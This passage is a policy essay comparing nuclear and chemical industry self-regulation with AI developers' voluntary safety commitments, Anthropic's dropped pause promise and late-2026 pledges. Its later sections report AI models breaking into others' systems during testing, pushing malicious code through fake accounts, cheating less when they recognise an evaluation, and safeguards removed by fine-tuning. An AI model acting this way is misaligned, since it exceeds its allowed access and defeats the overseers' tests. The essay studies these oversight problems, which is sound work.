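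Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Andrew King had been more optimistic, and his article for the Tuck School of Business cited a federal report that credited his research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

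What the auditors checked probably explains much of this. Certification requires a company to have a system for setting and reviewing its goals but doesn't set a level of emissions, according to an earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). Government rules also covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities in 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, so even strict auditors would often have been checking what companies already had to do by law.

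Members did benefit, though. Li and Khanna (2018) found in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* that the federal workplace safety agency carried out fewer planned inspections at members' plants than at others.

### Why INPO had more power over its members

INPO's evaluators examine how well people do their jobs, which is harder to fake than the paperwork of a management system. This may help explain why INPO had more power than self-policing in chemicals. Neither fear of a competitor's accident nor outside inspection can explain the difference alone, since chemical companies had the same fear and inspection changed little in their industry.

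They can do this partly because the industry is small and its plants are alike. INPO serves just over 20 utilities, and someone who has run one reactor can usually judge another. Chief executives can also remember which of their peers runs the worst plant. The 1,500 chemical companies that King and Lenox studied made products as different as industrial gases and synthetic fibres, and only 130 to 160 of them belonged to the programme. Most utilities also had local monopolies when INPO began, so they could share what they knew without helping a competitor.

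The two industries differed most in what could happen to a company that refused to improve. A chemical maker risked only its trade association membership, but a nuclear operator at odds with INPO could face trouble with its insurer and scrutiny from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close its plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Peach Bottom case suggests that the threat had to be real, because the plant's managers resisted private criticism until the NRC acted.

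That government backing may now be weakening. Camacho reported in April 2026 that the NRC was planning fewer plant inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture and described INPO's checks as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Many new reactor companies were hesitating to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small reactors. The established utilities can't make these companies join, although an accident at a start-up's reactor could turn the public against the utilities' plants too.

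## Have AI developers kept the safety promises they made?

American nuclear operators knew that a regulator could close their plants if they ignored INPO for too long. AI developers have made most of their safety promises without such a threat. The leading companies have mostly kept the less demanding promises, such as testing models before release and publishing the results. Anthropic also made a more demanding promise, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 and is not known to have stopped training because of it.

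The table lists the main promises. None of them came with an announced penalty for a company that breaks it.

| Promise | Who wrote or brokered it | Who accepted it | What it mainly asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | US government | 7 companies, 16 by July 2024 | Test models, guard them against theft, publish reports |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Four developers, no government | 6 member companies | Share research and warnings |
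| Frontier safety frameworks, from September 2023 | Each company for itself | The company that wrote it | Add safeguards as models become more dangerous |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a framework and hold back models that are too risky |
| White House accord, September 2026 | US government | 6 companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee |
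| Paris Call, November 2026 | French government | 10 companies and 6 countries | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, after a meeting called by King Charles III | Several large developers | Ten general principles |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments brokered by the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists the commitments. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders probe new models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to publish a report on each significant new model. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the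 numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Finally, they agreed to share information about risks, label AI-made images and sound, and support research on social problems.

The commitments on particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover a model that only caught up with GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

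A larger gap was that the commitments did not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The commitments required work and disclosure but prohibited very little, so a company could discover that its model helped people make weapons, report the finding, release the model anyway and still have kept its word.

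The companies intended to keep their safety commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, and the White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Within a week of accepting the commitments, four of the first seven signers founded the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium for research and information sharing on the safety of frontier AI. According to Ee and O'Brien, the four were OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Founding the Forum helped them fulfil their promise to set up or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, but xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The members fund the Forum and govern it through a board of their own representatives, and an executive director runs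 it from day to day.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, on subjects such as third-party assessments and thresholds for safety frameworks. These documents give companies a common vocabulary and save each from working out its methods alone. But unlike INPO, which inspects and rates nuclear plants, the Forum doesn't inspect or rate its members, so a member that ignores its advice faces only its peers' disapproval.

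In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about worrying new capabilities, threats from people trying to misuse models, and flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards. It published a progress update in February 2026. The members exchange this information in private, so outsiders depend on the Forum's own account of how well the agreement works.

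Companies have good reason to share some of this information. A week after the update, the Forum issued a brief on adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a better one to copy its abilities. Every member loses when a rival does this, so they all benefit from sharing warnings. They have less reason to tell competitors about their own embarrassing failures.

### The frameworks and the Seoul commitments

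Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to apply stricter protections against misuse and theft if a model reached a given level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The policy grouped these protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones, while Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

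At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to promise frameworks of this kind, and four more signed later. The signers agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and publish all this before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

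On paper, this pledge goes much further than the White House commitments, because it can require a company to give up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. A signer that wants to release a risky model can raise the threshold first, and nobody outside the company has the authority to block the change.

### How well do the companies score?

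*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed measurement of whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company carries out external red-teaming. Wang, Huang and colleagues searched the material each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if this material showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

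The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60 percent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all of which had signed in July 2023. The other ten companies, nine of which signed later, therefore averaged no more than about 47 percent.

The gap doesn't prove that early signers were more sincere. Most of them are large developers with staff who write safety reports, and the commitments described the kind of work they did. Wang and colleagues note that some commitments suited later signers poorly. A commitment to protect model weights, for instance, is barely relevant to a company that mostly uses other firms' models.

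Companies scored worst on that commitment, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. This is alarming if it means that their models are easy to steal, but it may mean only that they don't describe their security in public. Apart from the commitment to publish reports, the companies had not promised to show how they kept their promises, and a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief.

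The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because they had a deadline and required a published document. METR, an American research group that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and the same number in December 2025. Eight of the 20 signers had therefore still published nothing that METR counted as a framework.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators, using published material and companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers a D or slightly lower. None scored above a D for its plans to keep control of far more capable systems. The index measures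 how careful a company is, not whether it keeps its promises, so a developer that made no promises can still get a bad grade.

### What outsiders can see, and what it costs to be caught

Scores of this kind mostly measure what companies publish. They can show that a company has a policy, reports its tests and pays for bug reports, but not whether the testers had enough time, whether managers listened to them, or whether the company tested the same version it released.

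OpenAI came first in the study by Wang and colleagues, which deliberately left out leaks and press reports. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that the company had ignored employees' concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Citing company emails seen by the newspaper, Duball adds that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. These events came after the period the study covered, so they don't contradict OpenAI's score. But a similar lapse in 2024 would have lowered the score only if OpenAI had chosen to publish it.

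Companies have faced few consequences even when outsiders noticed a breach. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. xAI published only a draft framework by the Seoul deadline, then missed its own deadline of May 2025 for the final version. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. xAI published the report and the final framework in August. The criticism may have sped up their publication, but neither Google nor xAI had to withdraw its model.

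### What the promises changed

AI developers have changed some of their practices since 2023. Before releasing a model, the leading developers now routinely test whether it could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and they publish long reports on the results. In late 2024, government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, though no law required this.

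The commitments were not the only reason developers tested their models and reported the results. OpenAI had published a report on the dangers of GPT-4, including the findings of outside testers, four months before it signed the White House commitments. Its promise to test and report therefore partly formalized what it already did. The promise probably did more to make that practice normal among competitors, which is why a report three weeks late could cause a scandal in 2025.

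There is better evidence that Anthropic's framework constrained the company. Anthropic (2026) writes that it built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet its own ASL-3 standard, which it first applied in May 2025. The company is judging itself, but its account is believable because such filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, and tests had not shown conclusively that the model was dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI added similar protections to a product that July. Anthropic also credits the frameworks with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish their frameworks.

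Eight days before it applied ASL-3, however, Anthropic revised its policy so that the standard no longer had to protect models from theft by certain sophisticated insiders. The dropped protection may have been unrealistic, but the timing suggests that developers are most likely to rewrite a rule just before it takes effect. Anthropic describes the cost of the remaining protections as reasonable.

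### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The original policy also required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready in time (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). A clause added in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

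In February 2026 the third version of the policy removed the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Without clear evidence, Anthropic could not persuade other companies or governments to act with it.

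It also cited the political climate, which had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Its last reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

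The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any protection already in place, but that some stronger security measures are now only recommendations to the industry. Anthropic also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to publish a list of safety goals. It calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards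 them.

Part of Anthropic's promise to pause remains. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, as does *Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. TIME reported in February that Anthropic would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and that it would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

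OpenAI had written an exception into its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The exception is narrower than Anthropic's revision because it doesn't cover rivals that keep their safeguards but move faster.

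### A broken promise or a sensible correction?

Many people took Anthropic's revision as proof that private norms fail. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI developers worthless. He asks why anyone else should make this promise if the company best known for caution cannot keep it.

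The history of the promise supports this reading. It did not constrain Anthropic while the company's models were far from the higher thresholds. Anthropic withdrew the promise once its models came close to those thresholds, and it needed nobody's consent. The withdrawal also did the company little harm. By September 2026 Anthropic had published a prospectus for selling shares to the public, so the change had evidently not deterred investors.

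Others think the promise only made sense if competitors joined in. As in the games described earlier, a company that is alone in keeping a safety rule does worse than if everyone ignored it. The public might not benefit either. If Anthropic stopped, less careful developers would continue and build the most powerful models, and Anthropic would lose both its influence on the industry and the revenue that pays for its safety research. It could have kept the promise in name by making the higher levels easy to meet. It rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and withdrawing openly is at least more honest.

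People also dispute what the original promise meant. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commenters quoted an older essay about such conditional promises, which said a company would delay a model "if needed" until its protections were ready. One commenter thought it would be odd to read this as a promise to delay only if others did too. But the essay also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone, leaving responsible companies to follow rules that others ignored.

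The defence explains well why a company might be unwise to stop alone, but not as well why Anthropic presented an almost unconditional promise as a safeguard for more than two years. Vague thresholds are also a doubtful reason for dropping the pause, since a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has some reason to wait until it can. If the problem was that others had not joined, Anthropic could have offered to stop whenever named competitors accepted the same terms and an outsider could verify compliance. Such an offer would suit an assurance game, and Anthropic would not have had to stop if the others had refused. The conditions that TIME described are partly like this, but Anthropic's own leaders decide whether they are met.

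Whether Anthropic broke its promise to pause or was mistaken to make it, the promise was not binding in practice, because the company remained free to continue. The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. They require a company to hold back a model if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds, and they contain no exception for competition. No government has publicly treated the revision as a breach.

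### The pledges of late 2026

The White House accord of 29 September adds outside auditors and board committees to the promises of 2023. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is just President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord also includes an internal team that checks whether a company's controls work and whether someone fixes the problems found.

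One clause of the accord requires companies to ensure that their models don't break into computer systems, a response to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. It is more specific than anything in the 2023 commitments, and victims may notice a violation even if the developer doesn't disclose it. But the accord makes little new information public. The auditors report to the board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish their findings, whereas the companies promised public reports in 2023.

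The audits' value also depends on who carries them out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of its assessment. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. AI auditors could end up checking management systems rather than results, as Responsible Care's auditors did.

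The deadlines announced in December make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but they are still weak in places. According to Stan, each company will only "aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee by 31 January 2027. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

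People's opinions of the accord vary with their views on regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters it was only a start.

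Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts are the call's most useful addition, because different developers' models often share flaws. But The Next Web reported in November that the call set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed. The words "where appropriate" also let a signer decide that a particular model needs no outside test.

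The Dumfries House Principles are more general still. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held with AI leaders at a Scottish country house in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs conferences on international affairs, published them on 4 December. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the ten principles require that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans always remain in control. They also cover the environment, dignified work and the fair sharing of benefits.

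The principles cover matters that the other pledges mostly leave out, and people from companies that had not signed the September accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon, took part in discussing them. Like the principles that AI researchers adopted at Asilomar in 2017, they don't specify a test to run or a model to withhold. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. It is also unclear who has promised to follow them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signers, while the foundation's announcement names companies only as participants.

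## Which conditions behind the older successes hold for frontier AI?

The older private norms differed in other ways besides their penalties. The table compares the main cases on six conditions that seem to have helped norms hold.

| Case | Few actors | Visible breaches | Gatekeeper | Cheap to obey | One accident hurts all | Government behind the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
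| Recombinant DNA, 1974–78 | Yes | Yes, through publication | Yes, the funder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Gene-edited babies | No | Only afterwards | No | Yes | Partly | In some countries | Broken in 2018 |
| Gene synthesis | Partly | Rarely | Funder, from late 2026 | Not for small suppliers | Yes | Weakly until late 2026 | Large suppliers screen, some others don't |
| Forged internet addresses | No | Rarely | No | No | No | No | Widely ignored |
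| Do Not Track | No | No | No | No | No | A threat that faded | Failed |
| Web certificates | Yes | Yes | Yes, browser makers | Partly | Yes | No | Held |
| Flaw disclosure deadlines | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Little | Mostly held among large makers |
| Nuclear plants | Yes | To inspectors only | Partly, insurers | Often saves money | Yes | Yes | More reliable plants, INPO's share unclear |
| Chemicals | No | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes, at first | Little | No cut in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |

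Only the recombinant DNA rules met all six conditions, but a norm can hold with fewer. Disclosure deadlines work without a gatekeeper, and certificate rules work with hardly any help from governments. In all the cases that went fairly well, someone who could see a breach could also punish it, or call on someone else who could. Nine cases are too few to prove that this determines whether a norm holds, but they are a reason to give more weight to whether breaches can be seen and punished than to the number of companies.

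### A small field with followers close behind

The three leading AI companies have similarly capable models. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on an index of general capability kept by the research group Epoch AI, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Three companies are few enough for their chief executives to negotiate an agreement in person. But because their models are so close, a company that delays a release by a month may lose its place.

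The developers just behind the frontier are a bigger difficulty. Many publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

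Most other estimates are longer than Raschka's figure for Kimi. Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose data developers can't access. Raschka notes that the leading developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release.

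A rule that only the leaders followed would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by perhaps three to ten months. That time is valuable if others use it to repair software, but the ability still spreads. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about 1,000 dollars per browser version.

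A halt by the leaders might also slow the followers, if the followers depend on copying them. American companies accuse Chinese developers of such copying, known as distillation. Moonshot credits its own designs for its progress, and 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. At best, this suggests that Moonshot does not depend on distillation, since a new model may still have been trained partly on answers that its developer collected earlier.

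Some Chinese developers have signed safety commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, though it was not among the 12 companies whose frameworks METR counted in December 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, accepted a Chinese industry alliance's commitments on safety testing and transparency. Developers' actions are better evidence than their signatures. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attack code and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that such fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model.

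### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see that a company has released a model, but they can't see training or internal use, where some of the danger now arises. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cites this as evidence that some of the riskiest behaviour can appear before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also describes risks as emerging during development.

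Developers can miss their own breaches. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had entered other people's systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the batch in August while assembling files for METR, an outside reviewer. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Without the preparation for METR, the company might have overlooked the January incident for much longer.

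### Why a test proves less than a certificate log

Compliance is harder to check for AI models than for certificates or DNA orders. Anyone can look up an improper certificate in a public log, and the certificate is itself the violation. A DNA order may need an expert's judgement, but its sequence is fixed. A test of an AI model samples only some of what the model might do, under conditions the tester chose.

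A reassuring result may mean that the test was too easy. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate long research projects, but for this judgment it had to rely partly on other evidence, including some from Anthropic.

The model may also recognise the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

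A small experiment suggests that some models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 (the same model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards) a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

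Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. AISI (2026) investigated an incident in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An auditor can't certify that the developer has fixed the fault without knowing which explanation is right.

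Reviewers with more access can do better than tests alone. In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic misbehaviour was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

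METR then got much deeper access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares to an employee's. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it might help other developers. A company would have even more reason to withhold such evidence from a consortium that its competitors run.

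Full access may still not settle whether a company has crossed a safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes a later decision of the same kind and complains that Anthropic gathers data and then judges by feel. The 398-day limit on how long a certificate can last doesn't leave room for this kind of dispute.

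Gyges (2026) objects more broadly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff are socially close to AI companies and that Anthropic can revoke any authority they have. Closeness alone doesn't necessarily make oversight ineffective, since INPO also sends employees of one utility to inspect another. The lack of independent authority matters more, because a regulator backs INPO's inspectors.

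### Who could refuse to do business with a developer?

A good gatekeeper would be able and willing to refuse a developer, and would not compete with it. Chip makers have the most obvious power, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. But a maker that refuses new orders can't take back the chips it has already sold. Nvidia, the largest seller, would lose its best customers if it refused them, and it trains models itself. It has withheld chips from Chinese buyers because American export law required it to. Google designs its own chips and also competes with other developers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes chips for both companies and has no competing model, but it can't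 see what anyone does with a finished chip.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, can cut a customer off immediately. Ansari describes proposals for them to identify customers, keep records, verify claims and enforce rules. He finds that 15 of 20 technical methods for overseeing models in use already have a commercial basis. These methods are much less effective when people run downloaded models on their own machines. The largest providers also have little motive to act. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all train models, and each has invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. Oracle has no leading model, but it would be reluctant to cut off OpenAI, which it agreed in 2025 to supply with computing power reportedly worth 300 billion dollars.

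Large customers can leave more easily, since several companies sell comparable models and a bank or hospital doesn't compete with those companies. A bank could demand proof of compliance, as it demands security audits from other suppliers. But it would mostly care about leaked data and wrong answers, and much less about a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen. Some customers want weaker limits. In February 2026 the American defence secretary moved to shut Anthropic out of military business after the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

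Insurers are the most independent candidates, because they don't build models. But AI developers, unlike nuclear operators, aren't legally required to carry insurance for a catastrophe. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies, instead of setting conditions for covering them.

Apple and Google could remove a chatbot from their app stores within a day, but people could still use it in a browser, and businesses mostly connect to models directly. Google would also be punishing a competitor. In January 2026 three American senators asked both companies to remove X and its chatbot Grok, which was producing sexual images of people without their consent, but neither company did.

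The companies with the most power over AI developers are their suppliers, investors and competitors. A consortium might do better to get cloud providers to write its rules into their contracts in advance, if competition law allows it, than to hope one will turn away a large customer during a dispute.

### The price of delay

Screening DNA orders costs far less than delaying an AI model. A small gene synthesis company's main screening expense is paying someone perhaps 150,000 dollars a year to review the matches. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026 at more than 65 billion dollars, or about 5.4 billion a month. If delaying a new model by a month cost 5 percent of a month's revenue, the company would lose about 270 million dollars, enough to pay 1,800 such reviewers for a year. To deter a company from skipping the delay, a penalty would have to be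 at least that large, even if violations were certain to be detected.

Relative to revenue, however, the reviewer costs a small DNA supplier more than the month's delay would cost Anthropic. The reviewer takes 5 percent of revenue at a supplier that sells 3 million dollars' worth of DNA a year, while the delay would take about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's. A leading developer can probably bear the direct cost, but falling behind may hurt it more, especially if today's model helps to build the next. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. A company that only delays a release can keep using the model for its own research. A rule against internal use would remove that advantage, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the company was obeying.

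### Does one company's accident hurt the rest?

Within three months of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, five competitors had joined OpenAI in promising outside audits. Much as after Three Mile Island, an accident that killed nobody was enough to bring new duties for a whole industry.

Customers may react to an accident differently from politicians. Someone who loses faith in ChatGPT can easily switch to Claude, so a modest accident at one developer could bring its competitors business. An accident at one company would therefore harm the others mainly through the political response, which would have little effect on a foreign developer that gives its models away. A catastrophe would probably hurt all developers, but rules adopted only afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

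Government backing for AI safety norms is erratic, and developers face a less definite threat of government action than nuclear operators did. American officials have been holding back some releases without publishing their criteria, which gives developers a reason to stay on good terms with officials but not to follow any particular rule. AISI offers its expertise for voluntary standards and says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

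### Easier or harder to govern than the older industries?

Frontier AI arguably has advantages that no older industry had. A few companies do the most advanced work, and most of the hardware is in one country. Their models leave detailed records, so Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for misconduct, whereas chemical plants had no comparable record of every shift. Developers can also correct a hosted model for all its users at once. The companies' chief executives have publicly asked for outside testing and a slower pace, while American utilities founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident.

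A pessimist would answer that the companies own those records and that calling for restraint hasn't slowed them down. 佘 notes that in September and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagship models one after another while urging a brake on frontier AI. They could fairly reply that they had offered to slow down together, not alone. The deeper problem is that the danger keeps changing. The biologists could loosen their rules once their experiments proved safe, but the capabilities of each new AI model are uncertain again. A model may also recognise that it is being inspected and behave better than usual, which a reactor can't do, even if its operators can.

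The optimist is right that the means of supervision are better than those INPO had in 1979. But the companies control those means, and the pessimist has the better case on rules that are burdensome to follow.

### Which rules transfer best?

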